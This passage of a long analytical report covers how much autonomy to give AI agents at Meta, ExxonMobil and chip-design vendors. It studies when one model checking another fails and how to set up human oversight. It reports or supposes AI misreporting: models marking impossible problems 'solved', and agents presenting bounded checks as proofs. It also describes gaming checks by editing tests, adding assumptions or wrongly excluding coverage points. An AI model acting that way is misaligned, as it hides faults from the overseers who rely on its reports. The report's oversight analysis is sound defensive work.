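Some faults will get past any reviewer, so Meta also limits how far they spread. It releases a change in stages, starting with a small group of servers or users called a canary. Engineers watch for trouble and can quickly restore the old version. Other systems do this automatically, for example when errors exceed a limit.

Suppose a change goes first to 1% of servers (the canary), and monitoring there catches 90% of faults. If damage is proportional to the number of servers affected, a fault does on average 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9% of the damage it would do in an immediate full release. Halving the canary to 0.5% of servers barely changes this figure, but catching 99% of faults cuts it to about 2%, so improving monitoring is usually more worthwhile than shrinking the canary.

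Staged release works well for faults that appear quickly, such as crashes. It is much less effective for faults that appear only in a monthly billing run or when every server is under load. Going back to the old code also does not restore deleted data.

RADAR's daily caps limit the number of places where one bad runbook can repeat the same mistake. At the highest cap, a runbook could still make 2,000 faulty changes in a day. Each might affect few users, but together they would affect many, and engineers would have to find and revert them all.

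Meta already accepts containment as a partial substitute for review. In the system that Paraspatki and colleagues tested, the person who wrote a high-risk change can clear the warning by adding a safe way to undo the change, such as a switch that turns the new code off.

### Can one model check another's work?

When RACER writes a change and RADAR's language model approves it, one AI system is checking another. The value of the check depends on whether the two tend to make mistakes on the same tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) expresses this with a formula that builds on a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee.

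Let b be the chance that the builder's work on a given task contains a flaw, and t the chance that the checker misses such a flaw. Both chances vary from task to task. Over all tasks, the chance that a flaw escapes is

P(escape) = average b × average t + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is zero if tasks that are hard for the builder are no harder than usual for the checker, and positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

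Suppose 4% of the builder's changes have a flaw and the checker misses 20% of flaws. If the errors are independent, 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8% of changes have a flaw that the checker misses. Now suppose a fifth of the tasks are hard. The builder makes a flaw in 16% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, and the checker misses 60% of flaws in hard tasks and 10% in easy ones. The averages are still 4% and 20%, but out of 1,000 changes, the checker misses about 19 flaws in hard tasks and one in easy ones, or 2% of all changes. The product of the averages accounts for 0.8 percentage points of that, and the covariance between the builder's flaw rate and the checker's miss rate accounts for the other 1.2.

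Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio as the actual escape rate divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. Here it is 2% / 0.8% = 2.5. The checker misses 20 of the builder's 40 flaws, so its catch rate is 50% rather than the 80% its average suggests. An owner who puts 80% into the threshold formula would overestimate the value of the check.

To measure the ratio, an engineer can give the checker some of the builder's flaws and some flaws from an independent source. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on the independent ones, in this case 50% / 20%. Ghanem recommends measuring it separately for each type of flaw and again whenever either model changes. The two sets must be equally hard to spot, because independent flaws that are easier to spot would push the ratio above 1 even if the builder and checker had nothing in common.

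### Evidence that models share mistakes

Ghanem treats correlated failure across systems that build, defend and test software as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it across all three. The studies he cites come close to measuring it, and two of them compare programs that different models wrote for the same task.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write a missile-launch program. The new experiment ran 48 programs written by AI agents on a million test cases each. There were 429 cases on which two or more programs failed, 3.7 times the 115 expected if errors were independent. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same part of the specification, which concerns the smallest circle containing three points. Many of them computed the circle that passes through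 all three points, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in programs from several companies' agents and in all three programming languages.

Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But voting mainly removed the effect of a few very bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, probably because at least two members shared the circle mistake.

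*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where a second opinion would be most useful. Asking the models to be creative made little difference.

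Models also seem to be lenient towards models like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. These studies used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in code review today is uncertain.

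### Choosing a checker

The obvious remedy for shared blind spots is a reviewer from a different company, but it has to be capable. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) review solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. Of the 33 Codex solutions that failed, Claude fixed 26 and Codex fixed 21. This fits the idea of shared blind spots, but Claude was also the stronger programmer, solving 91% of the problems alone compared with 72% for Codex. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three failures and broke 13 working programs. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it also fixed three but broke only three.

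RADAR avoids some of this danger because its reviewer can approve a change or refer it to a person, but doesn't rewrite it. If the reviewer wrongly rejects good code, a person has to review it.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of planted errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability. Song also found problems in the records of the same-model reviews and had to exclude one set, so this evidence is weaker than Xiang and colleagues' results.

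*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection, but accepts that a builder and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. It recommends requiring agreement among a panel of reviewers, potentially based on different models. A panel would help with many errors, but the circle mistake shows that models from different companies can misread the same requirement.

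Ordinary software tools provide a more independent check for the faults they cover. A compiler or a memory checker isn't trained on the text a language model learns from, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same flaws. But each tool covers only the properties it was written to check. If the same agent wrote the code and its test, both may also reflect the same misunderstanding of what the program was supposed to do. Ghanem therefore leaves decisions about the specification to people, and his rule for setting autonomy levels counts a model's check only if someone has measured its independence from the builder.

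Human reviewers can also lose independence if they see RADAR's decision first. Anyone who looks at a change during RADAR's landing delay knows that the system has approved it, and may look less carefully. Meta could measure the escape rate better by having engineers review a random sample of changes before they see RADAR's decision. A sample equal to 1% of the changes RADAR has landed would take about 3,300 reviews, enough to distinguish an escape rate of 0.8% from one of 2%.

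## ExxonMobil's oil-field tools and a rule for limiting autonomy

Engineers at Meta can usually revert a bad code change. At ExxonMobil, AI agents also advise on equipment that goes deep into oil wells, where a mistake is much harder to undo. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues at the company published a method for deciding how much each agent may do alone. It builds on the five user roles that Feng and colleagues defined without giving a procedure for choosing among them.

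### Separate scores for capability and permission

Every system gets a capability level, C1 to C5, for what it is technically able to do, and an allowed autonomy level, A1 to A5, for what ExxonMobil permits it to do.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out one limited task each time a person calls it |
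| 2 | Reason well enough to help a person decide | Give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way back or another safeguard |
| 4 | Work out and complete the steps towards an open-ended goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt as conditions change | Run operations under policies that people set beforehand |

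Reviewers choose the permission in four steps:

1. They assess the capability of the complete system, which caps its permission. A C3 system, for example, can't go above A3.
2. They ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, whether the actions are reversible, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist.
3. If the risk is too high, they move down a level and ask again.
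4. If it is too high even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

The cap makes sense for general-purpose agents, since nobody should give an open-ended goal to a system that can't plan. It fits narrow automation less well. A thermostat can barely reason, so the cap would hold it at A1, yet thermostats run unattended without trouble. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed cap.

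### A data-repair agent and an engineering assistant

The first of ExxonMobil's two examples is a system that manages data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to find and fix gaps, one agent locates the missing readings, another searches the logs for the cause, and a third starts a "backfill" job to fill the gap. Each agent alone is at C3, but together they can pursue a goal through several stages, so the whole system is at C4.

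ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider this level of autonomy acceptable because users can compare the output with the true data, each agent reasons for only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. They rejected A4 because an unsupervised backfill job could corrupt data that depends on it. They also consider A2 workable, where the system recommends repairs and people carry them out.

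The case for reversibility is weaker when nobody notices the error. Zheng and colleagues warn that a bad backfill job can silently lower data quality. If engineers rely on wrong readings for a week before anyone finds the fault, restoring the data won't reverse the decisions they made that week.

The second example is an assistant for engineers who run oil and gas wells and review about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It searches the reports and operating procedures, reads equipment drawings, checks sensor data for signs of failure, and runs physics-based calculations to size equipment. It is at C3, so the cap would allow A3, but ExxonMobil runs it at A2. It gives advice, and people make every consequential decision.

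The main reasons Zheng and colleagues give for limiting the assistant's autonomy are that installing equipment of the wrong size in a well can't be undone, and that there is no outside source of truth for checking the assistant's conclusions. Conventional software checks the assistant's reasoning at each step, but a calculation can be consistent with physics and still be wrong about the well, for example because a field report left something out.

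If the automatic checks become good enough for a particular reversible task, ExxonMobil could give the assistant more freedom by moving that task to A3 while keeping equipment sizing at A2.

### Automatic settings, human choice of equipment

The company already lets other software change the settings of installed equipment. In gas lift, an operator injects gas into a well to make the fluid lighter and easier to raise. *Unsung Hero*, an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, describes an ExxonMobil system that tests different injection rates on more than 1,300 wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, then adjusts the rates remotely.

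During the first three-month stage of the trial, a person accepted or rejected each new setting, and production rose by an average of 1.87%. During the second, the system approved most changes automatically, and production rose by about 2.2%. This is a rare comparison of two autonomy levels for the same job, but it doesn't show that automatic approval caused the larger increase. The system gets closer to the best rate with each round of tests, so the later stage had an advantage anyway. The figures also don't show how many bad settings a person rejected.

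ExxonMobil is introducing automatic control of submersible pumps across all its Permian wells, according to JPT's *Maximizing Every Barrel*. The control system makes about 20 checks, including whether the surface facilities can handle the flow.

Automating the settings while leaving the choice of equipment to engineers makes sense because settings are easier and less expensive to reverse. An operator can restore an earlier injection rate remotely. By contrast, JPT reports that replacing one gas-lift valve in a deepwater well off Brazil cost Petrobras $5.45 million. Another company lost a pump in a Permian well and could not retrieve it. Neither case involved a mistake by an AI system.

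### Ghanem's five criteria

Zheng and colleagues leave the weighing of harm and reversibility to the reviewers. Ghanem offers a more explicit rule, which caps autonomy separately for each kind of action. It uses five properties:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
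- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether an independent check exists. If the checker is itself a model, its coincident-failure ratio with the agent should be close to one.
- **Exposure to attack:** whether an attacker could influence the inputs, or whether the action changes the AI system itself, such as its training data.

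| Highest level allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy: people hear afterwards, if at all | Easy to reverse, low consequence, easy to verify and little exposure to attack |
| Bounded autonomy: the system acts within preset limits, and a person can stop it | Too urgent for review, and either reversible or verifiable; or meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
| Approval: a person approves each action | High consequence or hard to reverse, with enough time for review |
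| Advice: a person decides and acts | Hard to verify, and either high consequence or high exposure to attack |
| Always a human decision | Changing the requirements or the preset limits, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, or disabling a safeguard |

The next table applies the rule to ExxonMobil's two systems. The ratings are estimates based on the company's descriptions, since Ghanem did not assess either system.

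| Property | Starting a backfill job | Installing equipment of a recommended size |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | High, if bad data spreads | High |
| Reversibility | High, if someone notices in time | Low |
| Time-criticality | Probably low | Low |
| Verifiability | High | Low |
| Exposure to attack | Probably low | Probably low |
| Level under Ghanem's rule | Approval or bounded autonomy | Advice or approval |
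| ExxonMobil's level | A3 | A2 |

Both actions satisfy two rows of the rule. The backfill job meets every condition for full autonomy except low consequence, so it qualifies for bounded autonomy, but its high consequence also places it in the approval row. The equipment decision meets the conditions for both approval and advice. Ghanem doesn't specify which row takes priority. Applying the stricter row is safer, and would require approval for the backfill job and limit the system to advice on the equipment. Both results fit ExxonMobil's decisions, although A3 also allows some reversible actions without approval.

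The rule applies to individual actions, not whole systems, so it would give parts of the data-repair system more freedom. Searching for a gap changes nothing, so that step could probably run with full autonomy while the backfill job waits for a person. The gas-lift settings would probably qualify for bounded autonomy because they are reversible and the next well test checks them. However, an attacker who reached the control system could do damage.

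This agreement supports the rule only modestly, because Zheng and colleagues and Ghanem both start from the idea that an AI system should have more freedom when its actions can be reversed and checked. Ghanem also wrote the rule for software security, and cautions that a rule for physical systems would have to treat consequences separately because physical actions are often irreversible.

### Actions too fast for approval

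Some actions are useful only if they happen immediately. If a computer is sending stolen data to an attacker, the data could be gone before anyone reads an approval request. Ghanem's solution is a pre-authorised action envelope, a set of actions that a named person approves in advance, with limits on how the system may use them.

The system can take any action inside the envelope immediately, while people watch and can intervene. They later audit a sample of these actions. The system must wait for approval before taking any action outside the envelope, even an urgent one. An action can be in the envelope only if it can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate. For example, a security system might block a suspicious source of traffic for an hour, after which the block expires automatically.

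An envelope for a gas-lift controller might let it change the injection rate by up to 5% a day within a fixed range, and require it to restore the last good setting if the well's pressure moved outside normal limits. Only an engineer could widen the range, and the company would record who made the decision.

The rule is less clear about urgent actions that are irreversible. Ghanem's description of the envelope excludes them, but the conditions for bounded autonomy allow an urgent action that is verifiable, even if it is irreversible. This matters in heavy industry, where an emergency shutdown might damage equipment and waiting might injure people. Before such an emergency happens, the designers have to compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting.

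Ghanem also proposes that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample inside an envelope will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, but Anthropic's August experiment makes it plausible, since testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. However, even a perfect audit of 5% of actions finds only about 5% of the errors directly. To do better, it would have to uncover faults that engineers could fix everywhere. An audit also comes after the action, so it is a poor substitute for approval when the damage is irreversible.

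### How advice can mislead an engineer

An advice-only system can still cause the wrong equipment to go into a well if an engineer follows a bad recommendation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that advice can make human decisions worse. They reply that a failure at A2 is a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch, and that the person who decides remains responsible.

This reply depends on how often the reviewer catches it, and ExxonMobil hasn't published a catch rate. The lack of a ground truth, one of the company's reasons for keeping the assistant at A2, also makes the reviewer's job harder. Zheng and colleagues expect engineers to make up for this with judgement and unwritten knowledge of the field. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows the well, but less so for one who relies on the assistant's summary.

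The wording of an answer can also hide a problem. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid and an impossible version. In one impossible version, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down although the stated loads would lift it. The models could mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 answers, the model mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported "solved". Five of those answers mentioned the correction only in the accompanying prose, so an engineer who read only the final result would miss it. The correction might also be wrong. In the beam problem, the models usually ignored the gauge, but on a real site the gauge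 could be right and the recorded load wrong.

Other models did better, and three of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Yang and Wang also let four models mark a problem "flawed" and asked them to explain the defect. With this clearer answer format, three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. An assistant that sizes equipment should at least list any reading it changed or ignored next to its recommendation.

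The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is very different from well engineering, but redoing a sizing calculation also takes much more effort than accepting one.

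Omissions are harder still to catch. If the assistant overlooks an important field report, the engineer has no recommendation to question. ExxonMobil could estimate how often this happens by having engineers read a random sample of the reports the assistant passed over. If they read 300 and found none that were important, the rule of three would put the share of important ones below about 1%. At 20,000 reports a year, the assistant could still miss almost 200 important ones.

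*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies in six other countries, supports keeping language models out of direct control, advising that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. It also warns that false information from an AI system can lead people to damage equipment or run it unsafely, and that operators who depend on AI can lose the skill to work without it. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear.

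Ghanem's more specific remedy is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. An engineer might write down a reasonable range of tubing sizes for a well, then investigate if the assistant's recommendation falls outside it. Doing this for every report would cancel much of the time saved, so it makes most sense for decisions that are expensive to reverse. For routine work, Ghanem suggests planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers who never override a system known to make mistakes are probably not checking its answers.

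### Setting the cut-offs and testing the results

Neither method defines how much risk is too much. ExxonMobil relies on its own risk questionnaires and trained advisers, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that other organisations use whatever process they already have. Ghanem leaves the boundary between "low" and "high" to the person accountable for the system, so two companies could follow the same rule and give the same agent different levels of autonomy. Ghanem accepts that leaving the boundary open makes the rule easier to adopt but makes organisations harder to compare.

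A fixed limit would make decisions more consistent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires every autonomous action to be reversible in less than five minutes. A change to an injection rate could pass this test, while a data repair that takes an hour to reverse would fail. But the limit covers only the time needed to undo an action, not to notice that it was wrong. A bad injection rate that takes two minutes to correct could reduce production for weeks before anyone notices it.

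The threshold formula can provide a cut-off for high-consequence decisions. In the earlier example with a $50 review, 200 error-free trials justified letting an agent act alone when the possible loss was no more than about $4,200. An organisation could treat any decision with a larger possible loss as high consequence, and lower the cut-off if the agent's record gets worse.

It is also unknown whether either method prevents harm. Zheng and colleagues write that the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they report no error rates or comparisons with other autonomy levels. They leave evaluation to future work, including tests of whether different reviewers would assign the same level. Ghanem makes a conceptual argument with no new experiment and presents several claims as hypotheses for others to test.

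Evidence is scarce in neighbouring fields too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It found 13 operational systems, none of which had been evaluated on the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back.

Because ExxonMobil considers both A2 and A3 acceptable for its data-repair system, it could randomly assign each data gap to one level or the other, then compare the number of bad repairs, the time before someone noticed them and the hours staff spent. A similar trial for equipment sizing would take much longer, because a wrong choice may not become apparent until the equipment has been in the well for months.

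## Chip design, where untested cases are found after manufacture

Until a chip design goes to the factory, an engineer can correct a mistake in it by editing a file. After that, every chip contains the mistake, and fixing it can take several months and cost millions of dollars. AI agents now write both chip designs and the tests meant to find mistakes in those designs, so it is important to know what the tests have missed.

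### From specification to tape-out

A chip project begins with a specification, which describes what the chip must do. Engineers turn it into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines the values the circuit stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. Verification checks that the RTL does what the specification requires, mostly by simulating it with test inputs. Software converts the RTL into logic gates and then into a physical layout. Sign-off is the decision that the design is ready, and tape-out is its release to manufacture.

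Fixing a bug after tape-out usually requires a respin, a corrected version of the chip. The factory prints each layer of a chip through a photomask, a glass plate that carries the layer's pattern. Rojas (2026), in *A single stack of glass plates for one advanced chip design*, puts the cost of a set of 60 to 100 masks for the advanced 3-nanometre process at $20 million to $30 million. The article does not clearly source this figure, but SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) projected that 3-nanometre sets would approach $40 million. It put sets for the older 28-nanometre process at just over $1 million.

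A respin can reuse any mask that hasn't changed. Rojas puts the cost of one of the most advanced masks at $300,000 to $500,000, so replacing ten would cost $3 million to $5 million, plus the cost of making new chips to test. The delay can be worse than the expense. According to SemiAnalysis, each revision takes a few months, and Intel's Ice Lake server chip needed six revisions before it shipped.

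The escalation threshold therefore falls sharply at tape-out. Suppose a review of a design change costs $500 and catches 80% of errors. Early in the project, when an error might cost $2,000 to fix, the review is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 31%. For the last change before tape-out, when an error could cause a $5 million respin, the review is worth its cost if that chance is above one in 8,000.

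Very few chips work first time. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported success with their first version, compared with 14.4% in 2024. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* on Verification Academy, Siemens' training site, lists 320 respondents on chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Siemens recruited participants the same way in both years, so the comparison is reasonable. But the 2026 sample included many people working on processors and AI accelerators, and the survey doesn't establish why the figure fell.

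### What coverage and proof measure

Engineers use three main measures to decide whether they have tested a design enough:

- **Code coverage** is the share of the design's code that the tests have exercised. It counts lines, branches, conditions and toggles (whether each bit has switched from 0 to 1 and back).
- **Functional coverage** is the share of situations on a list that the tests have reached. Engineers write the list from the specification.
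- **Formal proof** shows mathematically that a property, such as "the buffer never loses an item", holds for every sequence of inputs that the stated assumptions allow.

A small example shows how 100% code coverage can leave a gap. A buffer holds up to four items on their way from one part of a chip to another. It stores a count of its items and a "blocked" flag that stops new ones from entering. At each tick it applies four rules in order, and a later rule can override an earlier one:

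1. If reset is on, set the count to 0 and turn the flag off.
2. If the buffer was full at the start of the tick, turn the flag on.
3. If an item leaves, subtract one from the count and turn the flag off.
4. If an item enters, add one to the count.

At most one item moves per tick, and none moves during a reset. An item can enter only if a slot is free and the flag is off.

The tests fill the buffer, empty it, and reset it twice, once when it is empty and once when it holds one item. Every rule runs, every condition is true at some point and false at another, and every bit switches both ways, so code coverage is 100%. But if a reset arrives when the buffer is full, rule 1 turns the flag off and rule 2 turns it back on. The buffer is now empty, but the flag keeps new items out. An item leaving would clear the flag, but there are none left, so the buffer is stuck until the next reset.

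Functional coverage would reveal this gap if an engineer had listed all ten combinations of item count (zero to four) and reset (on or off), because the tests reached only seven of them.

A formal tool could also find the bug if someone gave it the property "the flag is off after every reset". It would return a failing sequence of five ticks, in which four items enter and a reset follows. A bounded check, which examines only a fixed number of ticks from the start, would miss the bug if it stopped after four. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) therefore warns against reducing every tool's result to "success". An agent that reports a bounded check as a proof hides from the reviewer that longer sequences were not checked.

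All three measures can also miss problems between parts that different teams tested separately. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a finished product can fail under real operating conditions even when coverage is complete and formal properties pass.

### Intel's 1994 division bug

When Intel's Pentium processor divided two numbers, it looked up each digit of the answer in a table built into the chip. Five entries were 0 but should have been 2. A division that used one of them could give a slightly wrong result. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

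The mathematician Thomas Nicely found the fault in 1994 when calculations with prime numbers gave inconsistent results. Intel estimated that it affected about one in nine billion random divisions. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A simulator that performed 1,000 divisions a second would need about ten months.

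Intel calculated that the fault would give a typical spreadsheet user an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated one every 24 days because it made different assumptions about which numbers people divide. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After public criticism, it offered a replacement to everyone and took a charge of $475 million. The loss depended far more on the number of chips sold and on customers' trust than on the error rate.

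Complete code coverage would not have exposed the bug, because every line of code can run even when a table entry is wrong. A functional coverage list with one item for each table entry that the division method needs would have exposed it, if someone had derived the list from the mathematics. A list that a program generated from the faulty table would have omitted the same five entries.

### Autonomy levels and the 2026 agents

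Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most chip design software, and all three introduced more autonomous agents in 2026. *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering* (Nenni, 2026) describes the five levels that Synopsys presented in March.

| Level | What the AI does | Who coordinates the work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Acts as a co-pilot that helps engineers use the design software | Engineer |
| L2 | Completes individual tasks, with one agent for each | Engineer |
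| L3 | Runs a longer process with several agents | The agents, among themselves |
| L4 | Plans across tasks and adapts as results come in | A reasoning agent above the others |
| L5 | Works with much greater autonomy; Synopsys was still exploring this level | Not yet defined |

Synopsys (2026) demonstrated an L4 system that writes RTL from a specification, checks its style, writes tests and repeats verification until it meets its targets. Semiconductor Engineering's *How AI Will Automate Chip Design* reports that Cadence also uses five levels, which mirror those for self-driving cars. Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) places its ChipStack agent at Level 5. The agent does similar work and fixes the bugs it finds in the RTL. It returns critical design decisions to engineers, who still give final approval.

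On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that hands consequential decisions to a person is at L4, so Cadence's Level 5 is not the highest level of autonomy on that scale. Neither that scale nor the vendors' scales account for how hard a change is to undo, so an agent at the same level could be editing an early draft or the final version before tape-out.

The most important new ability is closing coverage in a loop. The agent runs the tests, reads the coverage report, writes tests for whatever was missed and repeats the process. Engineers did much of this by hand before the agents of 2026.

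| Vendor | What its agent does unaided | Vendor's own claim | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Plans tests, closes coverage and traces the causes of failures | Up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage | Customers evaluating it in July 2026 |
| Cadence | Writes and verifies RTL, and fixes bugs | More than 40 times faster; five weeks cut to under a day | Early access due in the second half of 2026 |
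| Siemens | Measures the speed and power of a chip's standard circuits, and fixes problems in the process | More than 10 times faster | Demonstrated in July 2026 |

The Cadence figures come from Cadence (2026), and the Siemens figures come from Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*. In *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, Burke (2026) was still waiting for audited baselines to support the 50-fold claim. Burke also says hardware engineers treat autonomy labels as marketing until someone proves them.

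Even if the claims are right, whole projects won't speed up by the same factor. Verification Academy reports that verification takes roughly half of project time. If an agent did all of it 50 times faster and nothing else changed, the project would take 51% as long (0.5 + 0.5/50 = 0.51), so it would finish about twice as fast.

In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported already using AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work.

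### Closing coverage with tests and exclusions

An agent can close a coverage gap by writing a test that reaches the untested point or by excluding the point, which means declaring that no permitted input can reach it and removing it from the count. Exclusions are often legitimate, since many chips contain circuits for features that a particular version has switched off. But a wrong exclusion makes the gap look closed when a reachable point is still untested.

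*Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (Mohan, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system developed at Google that does both. The table compares it with a simpler loop that asks a language model about each untested point separately. The first three blocks come from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project.

| Block | Coverage with the simple loop | With ARGUS's tests | After exclusions | Points excluded |
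|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial port | 43.6% | 96.5% | 100% | 70 of 1,982 |
| I2C bus controller | 42.8% | 93.7% | 100% | 246 of 3,906 |
| AES encryption | 62.7% | 78.5% | 100% | 4,120 of 19,147 |
| AI accelerator data layout | 58.2% | 65.4% | 100% | 2,756 of 7,970 |

ARGUS's tests were much better than the simple loop's on the first two blocks, partly because ARGUS first extracts the permitted settings from the specification. Without that step, 8 of 31 tests for the accelerator block broke the design's rules and failed their checks. On the last two blocks, a large part of the final 100% coverage came from exclusions.

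Mohan audited all 21,071 exclusions across these blocks and a fifth, larger one, and found no false ones. If each exclusion were an independent trial, the rule of three would put the false exclusion rate below about one in 7,000. But thousands of exclusions share the same reason, so they are not independent. In the AES block, 4,016 of the 4,120 concern a single protective feature that this version leaves off. ARGUS uses 12 classes of reason, and if each class counted as one trial, 12 trials without an error would only show that the rate is below about 22%.

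Some of the exclusions also need a better explanation. In the serial port, 48 of the 70 exclusions apply to the upper bits of a 24-bit timeout counter. A long enough timeout would seem to reach those bits, so they may be too slow to simulate rather than impossible to reach. In the largest block, testing left roughly 10,000 of the 295,540 toggle points uncovered, about 3.5%. The audit lists only 67 toggle exclusions, yet toggle coverage after exclusions is 100%. One exclusion might apply to many points, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

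Grouping exclusions by reason makes human review practical, because an engineer can check one setting instead of 4,016 points. A few hours of review cost very little compared with a respin. If somebody later turns the protective feature on, all 4,016 exclusions should lapse automatically.

*Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (2026) studies which coverage gaps AI-written tests struggle to close, partly to guide decisions about when to involve an engineer. In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026) used agents to find behaviour that no formal property covered and to write the missing properties, which increased coverage on open-source and internal designs. *Design Conductor* (2026) reports that an agent autonomously designed a 1.5 GHz processor that can run Linux.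 But *UCAgent* (2026) lists the limited accuracy of AI-written verification code as a main obstacle, so agents' ability to produce designs is not a good guide to their ability to check them.

### When one misreading affects everything

Suppose the specification for the buffer says "reset empties the buffer". A model interprets this to mean that reset removes the items but leaves the blocked flag alone, and it writes the design that way. It also writes a test that resets a full buffer and expects the flag to stay on, and it adds "reset while full" to the functional coverage list. The test covers that case and passes, so functional coverage is 100%, but the chip still gets stuck because the flag stays on after the reset.

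Coverage measures whether a test reached a situation, not whether the expected result was correct. If a design and its tests share the same misreading, they can agree and both be wrong, which Wang describes as "internally coherent and externally wrong". This is an extreme case of the correlated errors in Meta's automatic approval of code changes, because the checker misses exactly the flaws that the builder makes, and running more tests based on the same misreading doesn't reveal them.

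*Spec2Cov* (2026) generates tests from the specification and advises showing the model the design code only when it is closing coverage gaps. This makes the tests less likely to copy a mistake in the code, but a misreading of the specification could still affect both the tests and the code. It is safer for an engineer to write the coverage goals and expected results, or at least approve the model's interpretation of each clause before it writes any code. The model can help by listing clauses with more than one plausible meaning. For example, Wang points out that "preserve throughput" could mean one transfer per tick or an average over uneven traffic.

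An agent must also not be able to weaken the checks on its own work. An agent that can edit the tests can make a failing design pass by changing the expected result. If it can add assumptions, it can make a formal property provable without making the chip safer, for example by assuming that "reset never arrives when the buffer is full". Wang would keep the tests, assumptions and physical limits read-only for the agent, and treat any change to them as a change to the specification that needs separate approval.

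This matters most when nobody is supervising the agent. In Siemens' demonstration, the engineer is going to bed and tells the agent to fix any problem by itself. The task is fairly well suited to unsupervised work because physics-based software checks the agent's decisions at every step. An agent given the same instruction would be much more dangerous if it were allowed to edit a chip's tests.

### Which gaps should stop a tape-out

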